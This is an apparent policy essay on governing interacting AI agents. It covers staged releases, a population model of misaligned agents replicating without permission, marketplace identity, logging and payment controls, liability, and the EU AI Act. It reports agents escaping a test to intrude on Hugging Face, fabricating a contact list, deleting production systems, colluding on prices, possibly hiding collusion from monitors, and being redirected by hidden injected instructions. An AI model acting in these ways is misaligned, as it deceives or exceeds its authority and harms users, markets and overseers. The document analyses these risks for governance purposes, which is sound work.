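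OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that run all the time. When they launched in September 2026, only subscribers to the Pro plan could use them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release was limited because Dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In November OpenAI was testing Dots on its $20-a-month Plus plan (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*), and on 2 December it opened them to Plus subscribers generally. It said greater efficiency had made this possible, a reason that concerns computing power rather than safety. The same update let American Plus users complete purchases inside ChatGPT, with their approval, and let Dots sign in to websites. If complaints rise this month, it will be hard to tell whether the new users or the new permissions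 are responsible.

Some steps are too short to reveal much. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, to a limited set of organisations and promised it to ordinary subscribers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to find an obvious fault, but not to tell whether agents are learning to keep prices high.

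Companies sometimes hold models back. OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before it launched Dots on an older one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Limited use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure, then restored limited access once it had built new tests and better monitoring.

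Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has criticised how the company describes iterative deployment. He thinks the description favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop. A well-written stopping rule puts the burden back on the developer by allowing expansion only after a measurement is below a fixed limit, so the developer may not expand if the measurement is missing or unclear.

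A similar principle, called validated deployment, has the support of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries whom Singapore brought together in 2026. It treats releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent as governed decisions, each with clear criteria that depend on how independently the agent works, how sensitive its field is and how much it can do. The developer builds the tests, the organisation that uses the agent decides how much autonomy to give it and when to reduce that autonomy, and outside evaluators check the agent in realistic, changing conditions. Amazon Web Services recommends a version in which a system starts under compulsory human oversight and automatically loses autonomy when it detects a security problem.

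Validated deployment is least developed for agents that belong to different companies. Its supporters recognise that testing such agents may require several developers to coordinate, but they don't say who should organise it. A regulator could do this, and could also require each developer to publish its steps, measurements and stopping rules before releasing the agent to any users. A common requirement would help because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival that carries on.

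### Why a larger group can behave differently

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give a mathematical reason to increase numbers slowly. A group of agents can become dangerous just by getting larger, even if no agent in it changes. They consider a group of misaligned agents that tries to add members without permission, and they ask when the group will grow and when it will die out. Their equation uses five quantities:

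- N is the number of agents in the group at time t.
- τ (tau) is the average length of one attempt to add agents.
- p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds for each agent already in the group.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of its agents that the group can expect to lose during one interval of length τ, for instance because somebody shuts them down.

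A successful attempt adds κN agents on average. Since an attempt succeeds with probability p(N), the expected gain in one interval is κN × p(N). The expected loss is μN. The difference is the expected change in one interval:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here dN/dt is the rate at which the group's size changes. The group grows if the part in square brackets is positive and shrinks if it is negative. It is zero when κp(N) = μ, so the threshold is

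p(N) = μ/κ.

If the agents worked separately, each would have a fixed chance of success, q, instead of p(N). Doubling the group would double both its gains and its losses, so its size would not affect whether it grew. When the agents work together, p(N) can rise with N, and a large enough group can cross the threshold. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, in which an animal population dies out below a certain size because its members depend on one another's help.

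Suppose, for illustration, that μ = 0.2 and κ = 2, so the threshold is 0.2/2 = 0.1. Ten agents that succeed with probability 0.04 change in number by 10 × (2 × 0.04 − 0.2) = −1.2 per interval. If 1,000 of the same agents succeed with probability 0.15, their number changes by 1,000 × (2 × 0.15 − 0.2) = +100 per interval. A tester who watched only the ten would see the group shrink and might wrongly conclude that a group of any size was safe.

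To estimate where the threshold lies, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls steadily as the group grows. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, then

1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β),

where β (beta) measures how much the agents gain from working together. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In one illustration, the largest group that a laboratory has tested has 16 agents and succeeds 10 percent of the time, but a group must succeed 20 percent of the time to grow. With β = 0.035, a group of 16 agents shrinks, but a group of more than about 463 would grow.

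A better model can sharply lower the critical size. If 16 agents of the next generation succeed 15 percent of the time and nothing else changes, the critical size falls from 463 to about 90. A developer that had kept to 400 agents for safety would then be running more than four times that number. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to re-estimate the critical size for every generation.

Under a proposal called population pacing, a developer would run larger and larger groups of agents in a controlled environment, measure how their abilities grow, estimate the critical size and keep deployed groups below it. Current practice is far from this. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but Crawley and Tanaka found that the company's published results on security-related tasks cover groups of no more than 16.

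They present population pacing as a companion to the slower capability development proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of these headings refers to the number of agents. In the population model, a developer that froze its AI's abilities could still cross the threshold by running more copies.

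### How far the model can be trusted

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and say that it doesn't show whether any existing group is near a threshold. They have no field data on groups that grow this way. They hold κ and μ constant, although a large group might run out of resources or become easier to detect. In the invented example, if somebody noticed the 1,000 agents and μ rose from 0.2 to 0.35, the group would lose 50 agents per interval instead of gaining 100.

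The threshold is also very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this purpose. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a security benchmark and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the 16-agent illustration, the lowest value would give a critical size of about 1,780 agents and the highest about 88. Each fit rests on three data points, and the benchmark didn't test whether a group could add members. A regulator couldn't responsibly base a numerical threshold on this evidence.

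There may not be a single threshold. If a shared communication channel limits what the agents can achieve together, adding more may never produce growth. If agents in large groups hinder one another, only middle-sized groups may grow. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, these are groups of between about 761 and 2,610 agents. A developer that went straight from 500 agents to 5,000 would see no growth at either size and miss the dangerous range in between.

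The equation describes one kind of harm, and other kinds depend differently on the number of agents. The booksellers' spiral needed only two programs. A more modest point still applies to ordinary releases, which is that a good result at one scale is weak evidence about a much larger one. That is reason enough to measure at each step, even if the equation is wrong in detail.

### Who controls the numbers

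A developer may not be able to control how many agents meet. A limit on users isn't a limit on agents if each user can run several, and *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to allow this. Rivals add agents too. If the critical size is 463 and five developers each stop at 200 agents, each is well below it, but together they have 1,000 agents in the market.

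A developer can at least count and slow the agents that run on its own computers. To find the total, a regulator could collect counts from every developer, or the platforms where agents meet could count them. If the total is limited, giving places to whoever arrives first would encourage developers to rush, which pacing is meant to prevent.

Some harms may also appear only at full scale, so a small trial might miss them. But how many agents interact with each other matters more than how many exist. A thousand buyers' agents spread evenly over 50 cities make only 20 per city, while a thousand in one small town might be most of the buyers there. A developer could therefore test for these harms by filling one town's market with agents and releasing none elsewhere. This would work for used cars or restaurant tables, but not for a national share market, which has no separate local markets.

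Smaller steps limit the damage even where a separate trial is impossible. A developer that doubles the number of agents at each step can overshoot an unknown threshold by at most a factor of two, while one that multiplies it by ten can overshoot by up to a factor of ten. Going from 1,000 agents to a million takes about ten doublings but only three tenfold steps. If each step lasts a month, doubling takes about seven months longer. A month may still be too short to reveal harms that develop slowly, such as collusion.

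Open-weight models are the hardest case, because after publication anybody can run as many copies as they can afford. The developer could first offer the model as a service on its own computers, raise the number of copies in steps, and publish the weights only if the results were good. That would give the developer better evidence, but publication would still be a single, irreversible step, and the results might not hold for versions that other people had altered.

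## The case for regulating the places where agents meet

When a car buyer's agent and a dealer's agent bargain on an online marketplace, the marketplace's operator can see both sides of the exchange, whoever built the agents. In a market with 100 agents, the operator doesn't have to test all 4,950 pairs in advance, because it can watch the pairs that form. Supporters of this approach would therefore put the main duties on the operators of marketplaces, payment services and communication protocols. A developer could release an agent freely, but the agent would have to meet a marketplace's conditions before it could trade there.

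Amazon could have stopped the booksellers' price spiral by asking a person to confirm any price that had risen tenfold in a month. It wouldn't have needed to know either seller's formula.

Bariach and Law argue that no setting will contain only well-behaved agents, because some will go rogue and people will build others without concern for safety. They want society to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives that govern interactions as in aligning individual agents. In their fishing example, the ten boats that ignored the whale warning profited because nobody enforced it. Suppose the day's catch is worth $1,000. If a harbourmaster catches half of the offenders and fines each of them $3,000, ignoring the warning goes from an expected gain of $1,000 to an expected loss of $500, a change that nobody could achieve by improving the boats.

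*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared technical systems that would link actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) compares these systems to the ones that keep ships from colliding. Ships carry equipment that lets others track their position, speed and ownership, while most AI agents are practically invisible.

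In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution brought together 40 experts at a workshop in Paris. The resulting memo proposes five kinds of action, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*:

- Identify: create standard agent identifiers and registries.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other agents, including for conflict and collusion.
- Monitor: watch continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the agents.
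- Report: collect incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward good behaviour.

A marketplace could do most of the first four on its own premises, but it can't write liability law. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) describes the foundation's follow-up seminar on 10 September, which was about which actors should be responsible for each action.

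### One purchase, from entry to dispute

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a purchase that goes wrong. A company sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware, with authority to spend up to $20,000. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for a few days. Partway through, somebody at the company realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new limit. Suppose the price is $16,000.

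The marketplace could require both agents to have identifiers before they negotiate. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 specialists. The company registers its agent with an independent registry, which records who is legally responsible for the agent and issues an identifier that works like a licence plate. The supplier can't read the company's name from the identifier, but can ask the registry to trace it if something goes wrong. The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which lists the models it runs on, the tests those models have had, whom the agent acts for, what it may do and who approved that. The supplier would check more of this when the risk is higher, so it might check nothing for a $20 cable but a good deal for $16,000 of hardware.

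The profile could have prevented the bad deal if it had contained the corrected limit and the supplier's agent had checked it before closing. If it still contained the old limit, the check would have given both sides false confidence. A supplier that can read a limit of $20,000 will probably ask for $20,000, so it would be better for the registry to answer only yes or no when asked whether the agent may pay an agreed price. A supplier that could ask repeatedly would still soon work out the limit, so the registry should answer only after both sides have settled on a price.

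Agents are harder to identify than people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several instances of different models. They argue that the law needs at least a "thin" identity for accountability, which ties every action to a human principal, the person the agent acts for. Hadfield and colleagues want registries to track an agent's ancestry and permissions, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

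Next, the marketplace could give the new agent an entry test, running it in a closed copy of the market with existing members' agents and looking for failures that involve both sides. It could, for example, lower the agent's spending limit halfway through a negotiation. The procurement agent would have failed this test, and the company could have fixed it before spending any money. The test could also reveal that two agents attach different meanings to a word such as "deadline" or "authorised", which Reid and colleagues identify as a source of silent errors between companies. The test wouldn't find failures that nobody thought to test for, and it would become outdated as other agents joined or changed. But the marketplace knows when its membership changes, so it can repeat the test and suspend any member that fails.

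The marketplace keeps a log during the negotiation. Each company signs the record of its own agent's actions with a cryptographic mark that only it can make but anyone can check. Neither company can then change its part of the record without being detected. The log would show that the company lowered the limit on, say, Tuesday and that its agent closed the deal on Wednesday. A signature proves only that the company vouched for the record, not that the record is true. A log also doesn't prevent harm by itself, and when harm comes from many reasonable actions, it may be impossible to identify anyone to blame, even with a complete log.

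Spending limits act directly on the deal. If the marketplace's payment service checks the current limit with the company's system at the moment of payment, it will block a payment of $16,000. But the agent could easily get around a limit on single payments by making two payments of $8,000. A limit on total spending prevents that only if the marketplace adds up the spending of all the company's agents, and it needs identifiers to do so. Some of the necessary systems already exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder.

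Limits on how often agents can act work well for conflicts that aren't visible in any single deal. For example, a booking site could stop assistants from reserving every table in town by allowing each person one reservation per evening.

The marketplace could also add a waiting period. Before a deal became final, both agents would have to send a structured statement of its terms, and the two companies would have, say, 24 hours to cancel. A manager who read the statement would notice the $16,000. But the supplier would have to hold the goods for a day without knowing whether it had sold them, and managers who received hundreds of statements a day would probably stop reading them carefully.

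Automatic halts, which resemble the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, are for problems that build up across many agents. They would do nothing about this purchase, because one excessive deal doesn't disturb a market. Reid and colleagues describe a market with a few sellers in which one cuts its price slightly and a large population of buyers' agents switches to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. A halt or a compulsory delay could interrupt the cycle, but it is difficult to decide where to set the trigger. The report recommends keeping some triggers secret so that agents can't stay just below them, but this would make it harder for honest traders to predict when their trading might be halted.

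Finally, the company could report the incident. This wouldn't recover its money, but the marketplace could check whether other members' agents also check their authority only once, and could then warn the owners of those that do. Few companies report failures they catch internally, partly because they fear for their reputations, and the main public databases mostly record harms that have already become news. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers also publish regular "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter. These would give figures on how their models behave in use, including attempts at collusion, drawn mostly from data the developers already have.

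For this purchase, an up-to-date check at payment would have been the most useful tool and one of the simplest. It works because somebody had written down the correct limit. If the harm is that everyone pays too high a price, there may be no correct limit on record to check against.

### Three kinds of setting

All these tools depend on a marketplace having an operator. Reid and colleagues divide settings into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that all agents in a setting share.

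| Who governs | Example of a failure | Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Agents treat an invented document as real | Label each shared file with its origin | The organisation |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Sellers' agents settle on high prices | Monitor prices across all sellers and suspend agents | The marketplace, under terms that sellers accept |
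| Nobody governs the whole | One party poses as many agents to build a false reputation | Tie each identity to a verified person or company | Registries that agents join voluntarily |

The invented document comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which one non-profit runs agents from several developers. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The group spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, might have ended the search much sooner. The non-profit could have added one, and it did eventually ban o3.

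High prices are harder to deal with because sellers benefit from them. Sellers have little reason to investigate their own agents for collusion, so Reid and colleagues propose that the shared agreement require them to monitor their agents and report the results to the marketplace. The marketplace would also look for prices that move together. This wouldn't prove collusion, since a rise in wholesale costs can raise every seller's price at once. The agents' reasoning may provide better evidence, but training agents to keep signs of collusion out of their reasoning may teach them to hide collusion rather than avoid it.

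In an open setting, an agent may have no information about another agent except its reputation. In a Sybil attack, a dishonest party exploits this by creating many identities that praise one another. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner. A reputation system that counted each owner's agents as independent sources would be easy to fool, though owning many agents isn't itself an attack. A company can't fix that system alone. It can only treat strangers' agents as untrusted and limit how much its own agent may risk with them.

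A company can also enter an open setting without meaning to. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company's agent has to deal with an unfamiliar agent, with no shared rules between them.

The case for gates at meeting places is strongest in the middle tier, because the organisation in the top row of the table already controls everything and nobody in the bottom row could run a gate. The middle tier is still small, though. The industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected several agents by design, and mostly limited the agents that dealt with outsiders to narrow tasks. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but the suppliers still use human negotiators. Regulators could therefore set standards before businesses come to depend on incompatible systems, but they would have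 little evidence about which failures will be common.

For open settings, Reid and colleagues list five unsolved problems:

- Identity: technical standards for agents' credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues them, and there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid.
- Reputation: agents can escape a bad record by taking a new identity, and language models that summarise reports about other agents give too much weight to praise.
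- Halts: no operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and one that tried might have no legal protection if it interrupted other people's business.
- Concentration: a few agents might accumulate great influence or ability, but nobody can see enough of the population to detect it.
- Legibility: agents may develop shorthand that is efficient for them and unreadable to people.

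Each of these needs several organisations to act together. The report suggests that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise the work on identity, but none has taken it on.

### Inventories and access in Congress

Two proposals in Congress deal with parts of this system. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced one of them, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 3 September 2026, according to *Congress Is Building the Scaffolding* (Nair, 2026). It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write security standards for AI agents. These would cover continuous, machine-readable inventories of agents, continuous checks on what the agents do, tamper-proof logs, and records that link each agent to its developer and vendor. Federal civilian agencies and new federal contractors would have to apply the standards, but other private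 companies would not. NIST has already started on part of this subject. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, prioritises identity, authorisation and security, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents on an isolated server.

The bill responds to the July intrusion at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and carried out about 17,600 actions, by Nair's account. An inventory and a tamper-proof log might have helped OpenAI to recognise its own agent sooner, but they wouldn't have kept it out, because an agent that gets in through a security hole bypasses identity checks. The bill also deals with each organisation's own agents, and the summary of its provisions includes no duty to combine organisations' records or to test agents against one another. It would still make a marketplace's work easier, since members would already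 have records in a common format.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which was still a draft in September, is mainly about competition. Its sponsor wants small companies' agents to compete with those of the biggest technology companies, and they can't if the big platforms refuse to admit them. According to Senator Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the draft, it would do four main things:

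- guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms
- have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keep a registry of trusted, secure agents, with the power to remove products quickly if they betray consumers' trust
- require agents to be loyal to their users, protect their data and make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation
- direct NIST to identify technical standards for access and authentication

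A right of access conflicts with strict entry tests. If a platform must admit every qualified agent, it can't exclude an agent for behaving badly with the agents already there, unless the law treats such behaviour as disqualifying. The draft might reconcile the two by making the FTC's registry the test, so that an agent would need one public approval instead of a private one from each platform. But the standards in the summary concern an agent's relations with its user and the security of the services it visits. A thousand loyal, secure and properly authorised agents could still reserve every restaurant table in a town, and the duty of loyalty might even encourage them to do so.

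A workable compromise would give agents a right to enter but let platforms limit their conduct, as long as the same limits applied to every agent, including the platform's own. The FTC could hear complaints from developers whose agents a platform had suspended. The summary leaves some room for this compromise, since one of the draft's aims is to protect online providers from abuse by agents.

### Ways around the gate

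An agent that a marketplace turns away can go somewhere less strict. Hadfield and colleagues support limits on agents' access to payment systems, partly to keep rogue agents from accumulating money, but they warn that tight limits could drive agents to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity checks, no way to reverse a payment and little oversight. The researchers suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly approves it. Part of the rule would then depend on the agent's training rather than on the meeting place, and anyone with an open-weight model could remove that training.

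An admitted agent can also leave in the middle of a deal. The dealer's agent might suggest finishing the negotiation on a private messaging service, where the marketplace keeps no log and enforces no limits. In a demonstration that Reid and colleagues describe, security researchers used hidden instructions to make an agent accept messages over Telegram from a bot they controlled. An agent's owner can guard against this by letting the agent connect only to approved services, and a marketplace could make this a condition of entry.

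Evasion is less of a problem when the agent needs something that only a regulated business can provide. A procurement agent can negotiate anywhere, but it has to buy the servers from a real supplier and usually has to pay through a bank. If large suppliers and banks accepted only identified agents, most companies would get identifiers without anyone forcing them to. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) cites the precedent of HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. HTTPS became the norm without central enforcement because browser makers, search engines and others promoted it. Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, also made the necessary certificates easy to get, but no similar service exists yet for agent identifiers. Even a dishonest agent could have a valid identifier, just as a fraudulent website can use HTTPS.

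### Privacy and the power of platforms

Once agents shop, book travel and read email for people, a register of what the agents do also records details of those people's lives. The design that Hadfield and colleagues describe reduces this privacy risk by hiding the owner's identity in ordinary transactions. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm. Such systems could still inconvenience people who don't use agents, if those people have to keep proving that they are human.

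Privacy also conflicts with monitoring. To recognise collusion, a marketplace needs the prices, messages and perhaps the reasoning of many companies' agents. These records would also reveal how much each buyer was willing to pay. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove a simple fact, such as that it has enough money, without revealing its balance. But collusion is a pattern across many agents, so somebody has to see much of the data to detect it. An independent monitor with no business in the market would be safer than the marketplace, though it would be one more organisation that could leak the data.

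A marketplace that sells its own goods or offers its own agent could use an entry test to keep rivals out and call the refusal a safety measure. Even an operator with no products of its own may profit when sellers' agents collude. Suppose a marketplace takes a 5 percent commission on sales of $100 million. If the sellers' agents learn to charge 10 percent more and buyers purchase 4 percent less, sales rise to $105.6 million and the marketplace earns an extra $280,000. Buyers may eventually leave for a cheaper marketplace, but only if there is one. This is a good reason for a regulator to write the rules on collusion and check that marketplaces enforce them. Marketplaces have much more reason to prevent fraud and crashes themselves, because these drive customers away.

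Governing each platform separately also leaves gaps between platforms. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes that cross platforms, and favors dividing the powers of governance among several institutions, as markets do. If the procurement agent had found the servers on one platform and closed the deal through a payment service on another, each operator could have had a complete log of its own half of the purchase but no authority over the other half. The company would then have had to go to court over the $16,000.

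## The case for relying on existing law and liability

A company whose agent overpays for servers can already go to court without a special law about agents. Contract law decides whether the deal binds the company. Consumer law forbids sellers from deceiving their customers, competition law forbids cartels, and negligence law makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. Opponents of a new release gate think these laws, together with any AI rules already in force, are enough.

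The American administration and the European Commission have both taken positions of this kind, but they mean different things by existing law. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Without a federal AI law, Americans would depend mainly on the courts, state laws and general regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.

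In the European Union, existing law includes the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", although the Commission's thinking about agents is "only preliminary". In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But the Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the law, says that legislation other than the Act gives some protection but is "insufficient" for the particular problems of AI.

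### Paying for harm that nobody predicted

A court can decide who should pay for harm after it has happened, whereas a regulator that checks agents before release has to predict which combinations of agents might cause it. Developers that expect to pay for harm have a reason to look for problems themselves, and they know their own agents better than a regulator does. They can also fix a fault the day they find it, without applying for approval of the new version.

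Suppose a precaution costs c and would prevent harm worth R. It is worth taking if c < R. A firm that expects to pay only a share s of the harm will take it if

c < s × R.

A firm that expects to pay for all the harm its agents cause will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions against problems that no regulator has thought of. A firm that expects to pay for only part of the harm will skip some of them. For example, it will spend $2 million to prevent $10 million of harm only if it expects to pay for more than a fifth of that harm. A check before release helps only with the problems it reveals, which may be a small share of those that arise from combinations of agents. Liability doesn't require anyone to find the problems before release, but it becomes less effective as the share of harm the firm expects to pay for falls.

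When one company controls everything, people harmed by an agent can usually tell which company is responsible. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Amazon ran both the agent and the service, so its customers knew which company to complain to.

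When several companies' agents are involved, a firm may expect to pay for only part of the harm it causes. Victims may not notice the harm, may each lose too little to justify a lawsuit, or may be unable to prove which firm caused it. The firm may also have too little money to pay. If a start-up with $5 million causes $50 million of harm, it can pay at most a tenth, so even certain defeat in court gives it too little reason to be careful.

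Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that the law doesn't settle which company is responsible when three companies' systems interact.

Insurance could solve the problem of defendants who can't pay damages. An insurer pays the victims, charges risky firms more, and can refuse to cover an agent that has no spending limit or keeps no logs. It therefore does some of a regulator's work with its own money at stake. However, *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley have sought to exclude AI-related liabilities that arise from systemic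 risks.

Interacting agents are unattractive to insurers because they can fail together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. Claims will average $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will hardly ever pay more than 20 claims in a year, so it can set a premium and keep a modest reserve. If the clients' agents all fail together, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurance will therefore probably be hardest to buy for harms that come from agents reacting to one another. An uninsured firm still has its own money at stake, but only as much as it owns.

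### The costs of a gate

A new requirement before release would also delay useful agents, and Europe's experience suggests that the delay could be long. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to comply if its developer has followed certain technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to produce these by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). If developers had been barred from releasing agents until the standards were ready, even harmless agents would still be unreleased.

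EU lawmakers accept part of this argument. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, they wrote that missing standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They then postponed the duties, so developers could keep releasing agents without meeting them. If a release requirement isn't ready on time, it can therefore block all releases if enforced, or none if postponed.

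Licences may also favour large firms, because much of the cost is the same for every applicant. A $2 million test costs 20 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.002 percent for one that earns $100 billion. A six-month wait can also bankrupt a start-up that has only nine months of funding. If only a few companies can afford to apply, more agents will share the same few models and therefore the same mistakes.

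Licences plausibly favour large firms, but how much depends on their design. Lawmakers can reduce the advantage by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's July text does with revenue thresholds, though the exempt agents would still interact with everybody else's. Liability may also put small firms at a disadvantage, since a start-up may find it harder than a large company to pay for lawyers or insurance.

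### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act offers much more than general liability law, so it is a good test of whether existing rules are enough. It places most duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and some on deployers, who use them professionally.

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under other EU laws. The rest have a purpose on a list that covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify common agents by what they do. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, whereas one that answers customers' questions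 and pays refunds usually isn't. An agent acting for a car buyer would normally be outside the list too.

Marketing can affect whether an AI system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. General personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots could therefore count as high-risk, depending on how the company describes them.

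The high-risk duties have not started. The 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to release early.

Four provisions bear most directly on interacting agents:

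| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is | Practical start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks | December 2027 |
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| 72(2) | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system in use, including its interactions where relevant | December 2027 |
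| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | December 2027 |

Articles 72 and 73 are outside the chapter that the EU postponed, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so the two articles can have little effect before then.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers interactions between agents if they are foreseeable. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that providers will find it harder to call interactions unforeseeable as companies adopt common protocols for communication between agents. Yet the article doesn't specify how many possible partners a provider must test its agent against. Nugteren suggests that providers test kinds of situation instead, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different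 goals. Model developers would document what they know about their models' interactions and what they haven't tested. The firms that build and use the agents would do most of the testing, because they can see the setting where the agents operate.

Article 72(2) shows most clearly that the Act's drafters considered interactions. It requires monitoring to include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems" where relevant, and *Recital 155* extends this to other devices and software. But each provider analyses only what its own system encounters, and Nugteren finds no mechanism for sharing the results. *Article 72* gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The template could ask every provider to record the same facts about an interaction, which would at least make their records comparable.

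*Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, such as death, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly" could cover an agent that contributed to harm through other agents.

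The Commission's draft guidance makes that reading less certain. According to DLA Piper (2025), it describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. An agent that performs as its developer planned, but interacts with badly behaved agents, may not have deviated from anything. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes each incident and for leaving out harm that builds up over many events. The draft also gives users and researchers no way to report what they see, although patterns across several companies may be easier to see from outside.

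### The duties on general-purpose models

Article 55 is the only one of the four that already applies in practice. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and others that the Commission designates based partly on their autonomy and tool use. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

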